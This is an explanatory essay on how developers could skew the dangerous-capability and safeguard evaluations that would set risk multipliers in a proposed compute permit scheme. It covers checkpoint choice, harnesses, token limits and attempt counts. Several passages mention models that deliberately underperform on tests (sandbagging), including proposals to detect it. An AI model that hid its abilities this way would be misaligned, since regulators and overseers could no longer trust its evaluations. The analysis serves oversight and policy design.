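# Can developers manipulate the capability evaluations that would set risk multipliers in compute regulation?

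## What is a risk multiplier in a compute permit scheme?

A compute permit scheme would require companies that build the most powerful AI models to hold permits for the computing power they use in training. A regulator would fix the total number of permits, and companies could trade them, much as European power stations trade the right to emit carbon dioxide. One version adds a risk multiplier, a number that raises or lowers how many permits a company needs for each unit of computing power according to how dangerous its models appear to be. Much of the evidence for that number would come from tests of the models. A company whose models look safe would need fewer permits for the same computing power, so it would have a reason to influence the tests. No country is known to run such a scheme, so what follows is based on written proposals and related laws.

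### Why regulators count compute

A developer trains a model by running it over a very large body of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal part. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore keep about ten thousand of those chips busy for a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for such a run would cost about $70 million, and they report that the compute used to train notable models had grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010.

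Training compute appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so before training starts in order to plan for tens of thousands of chips. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure against its own records without seeing any code or data. Reducing compute also has a real downside for the developer, since less compute with the same methods generally means a weaker model. With test scores, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer might adjust its result on a particular benchmark to avoid regulation while the model stays about as capable as it was.

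However, compute is a poor measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring new capabilities, and new capabilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can absorb an attack.

The link between training compute and capability has also weakened since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes this to developers' greater reliance on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer that cuts training compute tenfold can make up the loss with about 25 times as much compute when the model is in use. This substitution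 works less well on long, hard tasks, and the best performance still requires both kinds of compute. But a scheme that counts only training compute would leave developers some room to avoid its requirements by using less compute in training and more when the model runs.

A permit scheme would also have to define what counts as training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first and largest run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The EU's AI Act counts the later stages too, which looks like the better choice for a permit scheme given the growth of reinforcement learning.

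### Christoph's proposal

The multiplier idea comes from *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a short article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. Christoph takes the EU's carbon market as his model. After that market opened in 2005, an oversupply of permits made their price crash, and the market recovered once regulators tightened the cap. According to Christoph, the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%.

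Under his scheme, a regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability. The regulator would then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period, and developers would obtain permits in units of compute. Developers could trade these permits, so a company planning a valuable run could buy them from a company planning a less valuable one.

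The multiplier enters at the point where a developer works out how many permits it needs. Independent evaluations would inform it. A developer that shows stronger safeguards and lower misuse risk would owe fewer permits per unit of compute, and a developer that fails to show them would owe more. Written out:

**permit obligation = compute used × risk multiplier**

Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator gives one a multiplier of 0.8 and the other 1.5. (These values are illustrative; Christoph doesn't propose any.) The first developer needs permits for 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and the second for 1.5 × 10^26, nearly twice as many for the same amount of compute. Christoph hopes that firms will invest in evaluation, security and safeguards to lower their permit costs. At present, their safety work may be little more than a publicity claim.

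He does not spell out how the multiplier and the cap fit together. The natural reading is that the regulator issues a fixed number of permits, K, and that the obligations of all developers together cannot exceed it:

m₁C₁ + m₂C₂ + … ≤ K

where C is each developer's compute and m its multiplier. The cap then limits risk-weighted compute, and the physical amount of computing can go above or below K as the multipliers move.

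Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement. The regulator would try to make cheating more expensive than compliance, rather than watch every run in real time. Some of the money from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same thing as harm, and he wants permits to be used alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. He expects trouble over which runs count as high-stakes. He also says that developers might split a large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and that the monitoring system might become a tool of government surveillance. He mentions gaming when he draws a comparison with the rules that tie a bank's capital to the riskiness of its assets, and concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than no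 pricing.

He argues for regulating compute partly because it is a physical quantity that outsiders can verify, whereas judging what a model can do is subjective. But the multiplier brings that subjective judgement back into the scheme, a tension he does not address. If the regulator counts the compute perfectly but sets the multiplier 20% too low, the permit obligation is also 20% too low.

Much else remains open, including the multiplier's range, how test results would determine it, and who would do the testing. Christoph does not appear to have published a longer paper that settles these points, though the World Economic Forum's profile of him lists tradable compute permits among his research subjects.

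### The tests behind the multiplier

Misuse risk depends on what a model can do and what stops people from misusing it, and each has its own kind of test.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model can do harmful tasks. Testers might place a model in a copy of a company's computer network, give it the usual hacking tools, and record how far it gets towards stealing a protected file. The result depends partly on the test conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) finds that the amount of compute an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) may use on a task strongly affects the capability it shows. Officials can therefore underestimate a model if they rely on a score from a tightly limited test.

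A safeguard evaluation measures the second. The testers may already know that the model can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. They spend a fixed number of hours trying to get that explanation out of the public version by rephrasing the request, splitting it up or disguising it as fiction, and they count how often the refusals and filters fail.

A developer who wants a low multiplier needs the model to do badly on the hacking test and its refusals and filters to fail rarely on the pathogen test. The developer can therefore cheat by understating the model's capability or overstating its protection. The regulator also needs a rule for combining the results, because a very capable model with strong filters and a mediocre model with none might present similar misuse risk today, but the capable model would present more risk if somebody stole it and removed the filters.

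### The timing problem

Developers would need their permits before a training run, or at least before they had used much of the compute. At that point, the model the regulator wants to test does not exist. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, notes that developers allocate compute up front, which helps in determining the amount of compute but not the multiplier. Heim and Koessler rule out capability evaluations as a first filter because they are hard to do and come too late.

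A regulator could get round this by testing the developer's previous model, which is finished and has its safeguards in place. The result would be ready before the new run began, but it would be a poor guide to a successor meant to be more capable. Capabilities sometimes jump, or appear to jump, while the underlying error falls smoothly, and Heim and Koessler warn that models beyond the current frontier may have dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict. Improvements made after pre-training widen the gap between the two models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as up to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The approach also wouldn't work for a new developer with no previous model, and a developer with several would have an incentive to steer the regulator towards the least dangerous one.

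Testing checkpoints, the versions of the model that a developer saves during training, comes closer to testing the finished model. The regulator could set a provisional multiplier at the start and revise it at fixed points in the run. However, checkpoints have not been through the later training that brings out much of a model's ability, so the testers would have to do some of that training themselves each time or accept scores that are too low. Checkpoints also lack most of the safeguards, since developers generally add refusals and filters towards the end. If a worrying score arrives when the run is 60% complete, the developer must buy more permits at the market price or abandon a very expensive run, so it will strongly contest the score.

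The third option is to test the finished model and then correct the bill, a step called settlement. Only this option has the regulator examine the right model with its actual safeguards. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) sketches a similar scheme, in which a company would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The drawback is that the correct multiplier is known only after the model exists, when a larger bill can no longer prevent its development.

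A regulator could combine all three by making a first estimate from the old model and correcting it with later tests. Christoph leaves the question open.

### Thresholds, presumptions and other relatives

Most existing rules use compute only as a threshold, a fixed number of operations above which a developer has extra duties. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 operations and required developers above it to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise describes thresholds as triggers for reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring. Belfield (2025) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing that thresholds trigger risk assessment and authorisation before a training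 run begins.

A capability threshold, unlike a risk multiplier, is a level of measured ability at which particular protective measures become necessary. For example, a model might reach it by being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler want compute to be used first, to identify which models deserve a close look, and evaluations to be used next, to determine what the developer must do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise hold that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Christoph's formula combines compute and measured capability into a single bill, which somewhat changes the incentive to distort results. A developer facing a capability threshold has most reason to do so when its model is near the threshold, whereas under a continuous multiplier a slightly better-looking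 result always saves a little money.

The EU AI Act already creates a small version of the same incentive. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 52, as published by the European Commission, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer avoids duties that include model evaluations, risk mitigation and reporting serious incidents (EY, 2025).

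So a European developer can already gain by showing that its model is less dangerous than its compute suggests. But the EU rule is a yes-or-no classification, the developer has to make the case, and the law treats success as exceptional. A risk multiplier would make such adjustments routine and put a price on each step.

The most similar proposal that ties the use of compute to measured capability is *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project and published in August 2026. It would control how companies divide their compute. A company might have to devote at least 70% to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. The government would measure the capabilities of the best models, including those that companies use only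 internally, and adjust the minimums in response. There would be no permits to trade, but a company could still lose something it wants if its models scored high.

Lifland and colleagues warn that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research ability to avoid harsher allocations. They think this is probably detectable by training the model further on such tasks to see what it can really do, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to fail. They describe their proposals as tentative and report no experiment to support this judgement. The think tank IFP has proposed a looser scheme, in which a company that crosses a risk threshold for automated AI research would get incentives to move its resources to other uses.

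Bornstein and Bedi's plan sounds closer to Christoph's than it is. They also want a cap-and-trade system for AI, but theirs covers inference, the running of finished models for users, and leaves training alone because they fear that a cap there would damage research. Its aim is efficiency. A regulator would hand out free allowances according to the formula

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

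where output is the number of FLOP a company uses, the benchmark is a standard for the power needed per FLOP, and the assistance factor is a number that the regulator can set separately for each company. The last term does resemble a risk multiplier. It acts on the allowances a company receives, however, where Christoph's acts on the permits a company owes, and it would respond to matters such as dirty energy or past violations. No test of what a model can do enters into it.

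Bornstein and Bedi assume that a company's loss in performance shrinks with compute x as 1/xᵏ, where k sets how fast, and that each FLOP costs a to run. Without a market, the company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Once a FLOP's worth of allowance has a price b, the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k, a and b all equal 1, compute use drops by about 29%. The number of free allowances does not affect the result, because even a company with spare allowances gives up a sale whenever it uses one. The same mathematics applies to Christoph's scheme, where the multiplier m would scale b and the company would face a cost of a + mb for each FLOP.

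*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes signed compute licences for AI agents already in use, but only where the harm is reversible. For catastrophic or irreversible harm, it calls a market inappropriate and proposes that an outside safety ceiling take precedence. This limit bears on all these market designs, including Christoph's, whose multiplier would use evidence about the kind of misuse that could be catastrophic. A price alone would let a rich enough developer go ahead, which is another reason to heed his remark that permits should be only one layer among several.

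No government is known to have proposed a risk multiplier for compute. *United States*, Tam's survey of American frontier AI rules and bills from late 2026, describes independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and powers to shut systems down, but no charge that varies with test results. The US has begun to license access to compute in one area. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The requirement depends on who uses the chips and how many they use, not on what the resulting models can do.

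## What does a developer gain from a low score, and what does the scheme lose?

The permit formula also shows what a lower score is worth. If accurate testing would give a developer a multiplier of m, and it manages to get a lower one, m′, it saves

**gain = compute × permit price × (m − m′)**

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing power, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer does a run of that size and permits cost $1 per 10^18 FLOP. This price and the multipliers below are invented. The developer pays $500 million at a multiplier of 1, $750 million at 1.5 and $400 million at 0.8. If the model's multiplier should be 1.5 and the regulator assigns 0.8, the developer saves $350 million. Each reduction of 0.01 in the multiplier saves $5 million.

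Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, though xAI's public statements are vague and the true figure could be quite different. At the invented price and a multiplier of 1, permits would roughly double the cost of the run. That is steep, but if a cap is to really limit training, permits have to be expensive enough that some developers give up runs they would otherwise have done.

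The developer could also use the lower multiplier to train with more compute on the same permits. Permits for 7.5 × 10^26 risk-weighted FLOP cover a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a multiplier of 1.5, or about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 0.8. A developer that received its permits free gains as much as one that bought them, because it can sell those it no longer needs.

The gain from a low score grows with the size of the training run, but the cost of influencing a test probably doesn't, so the largest developers would have the most reason to try. The gain also grows with the permit price. A tighter cap raises that price and so increases the temptation to manipulate the test.

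*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) derives a general version of this result. In its model, a firm can spend money on improving its AI, on doing well at a particular benchmark, or on influencing what the benchmark contains. Esposito and Zhang show that the return on influence rises with the stakes attached to the score and with how open the test's designers are to pressure. They expect firms to use that influence mainly to get favourable test items included and awkward ones dropped. These conclusions are deduced from assumptions, with no data on how firms behave. The model concerns firms that want high scores, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that wants a low score on a hacking test.

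### Smooth and banded multipliers

The value of a small change in the score depends on how the regulator converts scores into multipliers. Suppose it combines all the test results into a risk score from 0 to 100. Under a smooth rule, the multiplier might rise evenly from 0.8 at a score of 0 to 1.5 at a score of 100. Under a banded rule, it might be 0.8 for scores below 30, 1.1 from 30 up to 60, and 1.5 from 60 upwards. For the run in the example, a lower score would then be worth:

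| Fall in risk score | Smooth rule | Banded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75 to 65 | $35 million | nothing |
| 61 to 59 | $7 million | $200 million |
| 100 to 0 | $350 million | $350 million |

The smooth rule gives every developer a modest incentive to lower its score by a few points. The banded rule removes that incentive for most developers but makes it far stronger for one that scores 61.

Bands also make a developer's bill depend on luck, because ordinary measurement error can move a model into a different band. Suppose a model's true score is 62 and the test's random error has a standard deviation of three points. One test in four will put the model below 60. If the developer can run the test four times and submit the lowest result, its chance of getting into the cheaper band rises to nearly 70%, without any tampering. Under the smooth rule, a three-point error changes the bill by about $10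 million in either direction.

Simulations provide some evidence that firms cluster at clear legal limits. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) modelled markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error which strategies paid best and could copy more profitable competitors. The strategies ranged from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. About 37% of firms ended up just inside the legal limit under a vague rule, compared with 41% under a clear, machine-readable one. Average harm to consumers was also higher under the clear rule, at 0.202 on the model's scale compared with 0.175. The clustering barely changed when the regulator adjusted the limit in response to what it observed.

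He chose the cost and harm of each strategy by hand and gave the strategies near the limit more harm than ordinary compliance, so the rise in harm partly reflects that choice. He claims only to show that such clustering can arise, and does not estimate its size in any real industry. His distinction between real and measured clustering would still be useful to a permit regulator. In the simulation, measured clustering rose from 28% to 40%, much more than real clustering did, because the clearer rule also made the measurements more precise. A regulator that finds many models scoring 58 and 59 should investigate, but if it has recently improved its tests, the clustering may have existed before the tests could detect it.

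On balance, the smooth rule looks better for permits. It leaves the total gain from cheating unchanged, but it removes the points where a tiny change in a test score is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What happens to the cap

Low scores also let the industry as a whole train more than the regulator intended. The cap applies to risk-weighted compute, so the actual compute it permits is the cap divided by the developers' average multiplier, weighted by their compute.

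Suppose the cap is 2 × 10^27 risk-weighted FLOP and accurate testing would give an average multiplier of 1.25. Developers can then use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If they bring the average down to 1.0 by influencing the tests, they can use 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 25% more. The extra 4 × 10^26 FLOP is about four-fifths of the compute used to train Grok 4. At the true multiplier, the industry's training would count as 2.5 × 10^27 risk-weighted FLOP, 25% over the cap, even though every developer holds the permits it officially owes.

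If the models had really become safer, the accounts would look the same, and the extra training would be what the scheme was meant to allow. The regulator can't tell from the permit register whether the models are safer. Bornstein and Bedi contrast cap-and-trade with credit programmes, which give each company a baseline and allow total emissions to rise. A permit scheme whose multipliers fell every year would come to resemble a credit programme, even though the official cap never moved.

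The permit price might not reveal the problem either. Suppose developers spend a total of $2 billion on permits whatever the multipliers are. Permits then cost $1 per 10^18 risk-weighted FLOP both before and after the scores fall. The cost of permits for 10^18 FLOP of actual training drops from $1.25 to $1.00, but a regulator watching the permit market would see no change. If developers respond to cheaper training by spending more or less in total, the permit price will move, but the regulator won't be able to tell from that whether the models are safer or the tests are worse.

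Honest developers lose more directly. Suppose two companies each plan a run the size of Grok 4's and deserve a multiplier of 1.25. The honest one pays $625 million for permits, while the one that has manipulated its multiplier down to 1.0 pays $500 million. The honest company would have to cancel a project worth $1.10 per 10^18 FLOP of training, because the permits alone would cost $1.25. Its rival, paying $1.00, could go ahead with a project worth only $1.05. Trading would then move permits to whichever company is better at handling the tests, instead of to the most valuable uses as intended, and the honest company would have a financial reason to start manipulating its own score.

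Christoph hopes the multiplier will push companies to spend more on safeguards, but a company has the most reason to spend where each dollar lowers the multiplier most. Suppose $10 million of work on better filters would lower it by 0.01, saving $5 million on the example run, and $10 million of work on the tests would lower it by 0.04, saving $20 million. A company that looks only at its permit bill will pay for the work on the tests and skip the filters.

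Spending on tests can also be mistaken for spending on safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that companies may prefer to develop evaluations themselves so that they can shape them. This might be harmless if they only want tests that fit their existing way of working, or it might produce tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

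### The verifiability argument

The main objection to a risk multiplier is that it ties compute, which outsiders can check, to judgements about capability and safeguards that are much harder for them to check.

In Heim and Koessler's comparison, capability tests track risk more closely than compute does, but do worse on nearly everything else a regulator needs. It is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can produce large changes in the answers. Companies can choose which tests to run, and both companies and deceptive models can underperform on purpose (sandbagging). An outside checker needs much more information than a cloud provider's usage records contain, and may have to rerun the tests.

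When the regulator multiplies compute by a risk multiplier, the result is at least as uncertain as the less accurate of the two measures, provided their errors are independent. Suppose the regulator can measure compute to within 5% and the multiplier to within 30%. The permit obligation is then uncertain by a little over 30%, and metering every chip perfectly would only reduce that to 30%. The scheme therefore loses nearly all the benefit of counting compute accurately when the multiplier is a rough estimate.

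But the objection is weaker than it first seems, because a count of compute, however precise, does not measure risk directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, partly because it does not reflect how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should attach only light requirements to crude measures of risk and may attach heavier ones to better measures. By that principle, a permit bill of several hundred million dollars should rest on a better measure than compute.

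Christoph believes a rough multiplier would be better than none. Suppose half of all training comes from developers who deserve a multiplier of 0.8, and half from developers who deserve 1.5. Without a multiplier, the regulator charges everyone the same rate, and the fairest flat rate, 1.15, is wrong by 0.35 for every developer. A multiplier with random errors would be an improvement as long as the errors were typically smaller than 0.35, which is a fairly generous allowance. The range of multipliers also limits the damage. A developer that deserves 1.5 and gets 0.8 still pays more than half of what it should, because the regulator has counted its compute correctly.

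Unlike random error, manipulation systematically lowers multipliers. If every developer in the example gets its multiplier down to 0.8, the regulator is again charging a flat rate, now 0.7 too low for the riskier half, and the developers have spent money on manipulation. The understatement is unlikely to be uniform, because the developers that should be charged most have the strongest incentive to manipulate. A developer that deserves 0.9 saves $50 million on the example run by getting down to 0.8, while one that deserves 1.5 saves $350 million. A uniform understatement would be easier to correct. If the regulator knew that every reported multiplier was 20% too low, it could cancel the effect by cutting the cap by 20%.

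Scores would tend to be too low even if nobody cheated, because testers can miss a skill that better prompts or tools would have brought out, and are much less likely to find one that isn't there. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and keeping a safety margin above them. A permit regulator could build such a margin into the multiplier, but would have to guess its size.

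Whether a rough multiplier is better than none therefore depends mostly on whether it still ranks developers roughly correctly by risk after they have tried to influence it. Christoph points to carbon markets and bank capital rules, but these don't settle whether a multiplier based on AI tests would do so, and banks' own risk estimates have been a weak point of the capital rules.

### Reasons a developer might not want a low score

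Developers also have reasons to want their models to look capable. They sell capability, and some dangerous skills are closely related to the skills they sell. A model that is excellent at writing software will usually be good at finding flaws in it, so a company that advertises record coding results would have trouble explaining a low score on a hacking test. This commercial pressure gives less protection against deliberately low scores on skills that few customers pay for, such as culturing a dangerous pathogen. It gives none against overstated safeguards, because customers like to hear that a product is safe.

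Concern for reputation can discourage cheating or encourage it. Delaney and colleagues expect companies with a good name for safety to attract better staff and more customers, which gives them something to lose if they are caught cheating. But they also note that companies might make their tests too easy because failing a safety evaluation can hurt their reputation. So a company may have a motive to avoid bad results even before anyone charges it for them.

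Similarly, a company that understated a model's dangers and then released it would be in a weak legal position if somebody used the model in an attack. However, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies with no duty to document dangers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of them, and notes that lawyers commonly advise against putting dangers in writing. Such a company may be safest if it never runs a test that would give a worrying result.

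Staff may be a better safeguard, because several people would usually have to know that a company had rigged an important evaluation, and any of them might object or tell the regulator. Delaney and colleagues observe that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were each founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and that the values of their staff and leaders may lead them to do more safety research than commercial incentives would. They left values out of their analysis because they were unsure how values would affect particular decisions and thought companies might become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grew. A permit scheme would raise those stakes further.

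### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

Developers have sometimes rated their own models as riskier than the evidence strictly required. OpenAI sorts models by risk under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules with two main levels, High and Critical. It was already treating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, as High in biology. It rated the model below High in cybersecurity, though it expected its models to reach that level soon.

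The change came in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main hacking tests, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The tests involve solving professional hacking puzzles, exploiting real flaws in web applications, and carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category, but applied the rating because it could not rule out the possibility.

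OpenAI describes another choice that works against a company seeking low scores. Models sometimes refuse dangerous questions or give only a safe partial answer, as GPT-5.2-Thinking did 30% of the time on one biology test. Counting those responses as failures would make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

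These decisions suggest that developers don't always choose the most flattering reading of their results. But they are weak evidence of what developers would do under a priced multiplier, mainly because the High rating seems to have burdened OpenAI so little. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework forbids the release of a High model until the company has put safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the safeguards for this model included training it to refuse clearly malicious requests and automatically sending suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. The rating may even have had some publicity value, since chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the model was the company's first to reach High. In the permit example, a similar judgement could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

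OpenAI also took a narrower view once the rating might have required more of it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued a High cyber rating triggered extra safeguards against the model itself behaving deceptively or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

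OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its wording was ambiguous and that the framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

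OpenAI's reading may be correct, and Nolan reports no official finding either way. But although OpenAI was cautious when it doubted which label to choose, it resolved doubts about what the label required in its own favour. Under a permit scheme, the label would directly affect how much developers pay, so they would have reason to dispute the rating itself. The possible penalties under SB 53 run into millions of dollars, which is small compared with a saving of $350 million.

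## How far can choices made in testing move a score?

A developer can also lower its multiplier through ordinary testing decisions, before there is any rating to dispute. These decisions include which version of the model to test, which tasks to set, what software to put around the model, how many attempts to allow, how to count refusals and cheating, and which figure to report. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. If they make too little effort, the score falls below what the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation.

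Most of the measurements below come from testers who wanted accurate results. They show how far a developer could move a score, but not how many developers would do so. Under the smooth rule in the earlier example, lowering the risk score by one point would save a developer $3.5 million on a training run the size of Grok 4's.

### The version of the model and the tasks

A developer can choose which checkpoint to submit for testing, and it often finishes training with several variants of the same model. An earlier checkpoint will usually score lower. UK AISI received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A regulator with access only to the older checkpoint would have underestimated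 the model.

An outsider who can only send questions to a model over the internet cannot directly see which checkpoint answers them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The versions OpenAI supplied included the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions (METR 2026). METR reached both through OpenAI's interface, so it presumably had to take the company's word for which was which.

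The choice of tasks matters as much. Esposito and Zhang give a formula for how well a single task separates strong models from weaker ones:

**usefulness of a task = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)**

Here θ is the task's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The curve φ peaks when the two match, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how well developers or their models already know the task. A developer that wants a low score would favour tasks far too hard for current models, because a model could improve a lot and still fail them all. Leaked test questions, the usual worry with benchmarks, push scores up, so a multiplier would at least give developers a reason to keep them out of the training data.

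Even a large set of tasks may contain few that are hard enough to test the strongest models. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks METR uses would take a person 16 hours or more. Whoever decides whether to keep those five can greatly affect how well the test measures those models.

Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check the selection, but the answers could then end up in training data. Esposito and Zhang therefore want the tasks kept secret and the procedure for choosing them made public. A regulator could then learn that a developer had dropped ten tasks, and why, without the tasks being published.

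### The harness

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and controls what it can remember. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three harnesses across five models, treats a published score as reflecting both what the model can do and what the harness lets it do.

The harness can account for a large share of a score. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both results on the same day in September 2026. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next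 and condenses the history when it grows too long.

On the Standard harness, Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed, ranging from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Effort hardly mattered on the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best result on the Standard harness.

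ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. But if scores on a hacking test varied in the same way and fed directly into the risk score, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% would be worth $130 million on the example run. The developer couldn't cite cost as a reason for reporting the lower score, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

ARC Prize has a good reason to use the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and so allows a fair comparison. A regulator ranking developers might want that too, but one measuring the most a model can do would want the adapter. A developer could plausibly defend either choice.

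GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had done well at other games and at research mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score largely to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model needed about a sixth as much output.

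OpenAI looked for the fault because it was unhappy with the low score. Under a multiplier, a developer with a surprisingly low score on a hacking test would have no financial reason to look. It could leave an unsuitable harness in place and accept the result without tampering with anything. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so others can find this sort of fault, but an outsider who receives only a score from a developer's private harness would have no code to inspect.

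### Attempts and computing power

Models also do better when they have longer to work and more chances to answer. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, measured the effect on six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and set the limit on tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) well above the usual level. Each model had ten runs at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

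| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

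The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The software benchmarks already had generous limits, which may be why raising them improved scores so little. So a tight token limit doesn't always lower a score, and a tester can't know in advance whether it will.

For hacking, a tight token limit probably does hide ability. McFadyen and colleagues reused the institute's earlier results on 71 hacking tasks, where ten models could each use up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit, so even their scores at that limit are only lower bounds on their ability. Newer models also made better use of high limits than older ones. If a regulator kept the same token limit for years, the tests would probably understate each new generation's ability by more than the last.

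Extra answers raised scores on every benchmark, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where extra tokens had added almost nothing. More attempts make at least one success more likely. For example, a model with a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try has a 67% chance of getting in at least once in five tries.

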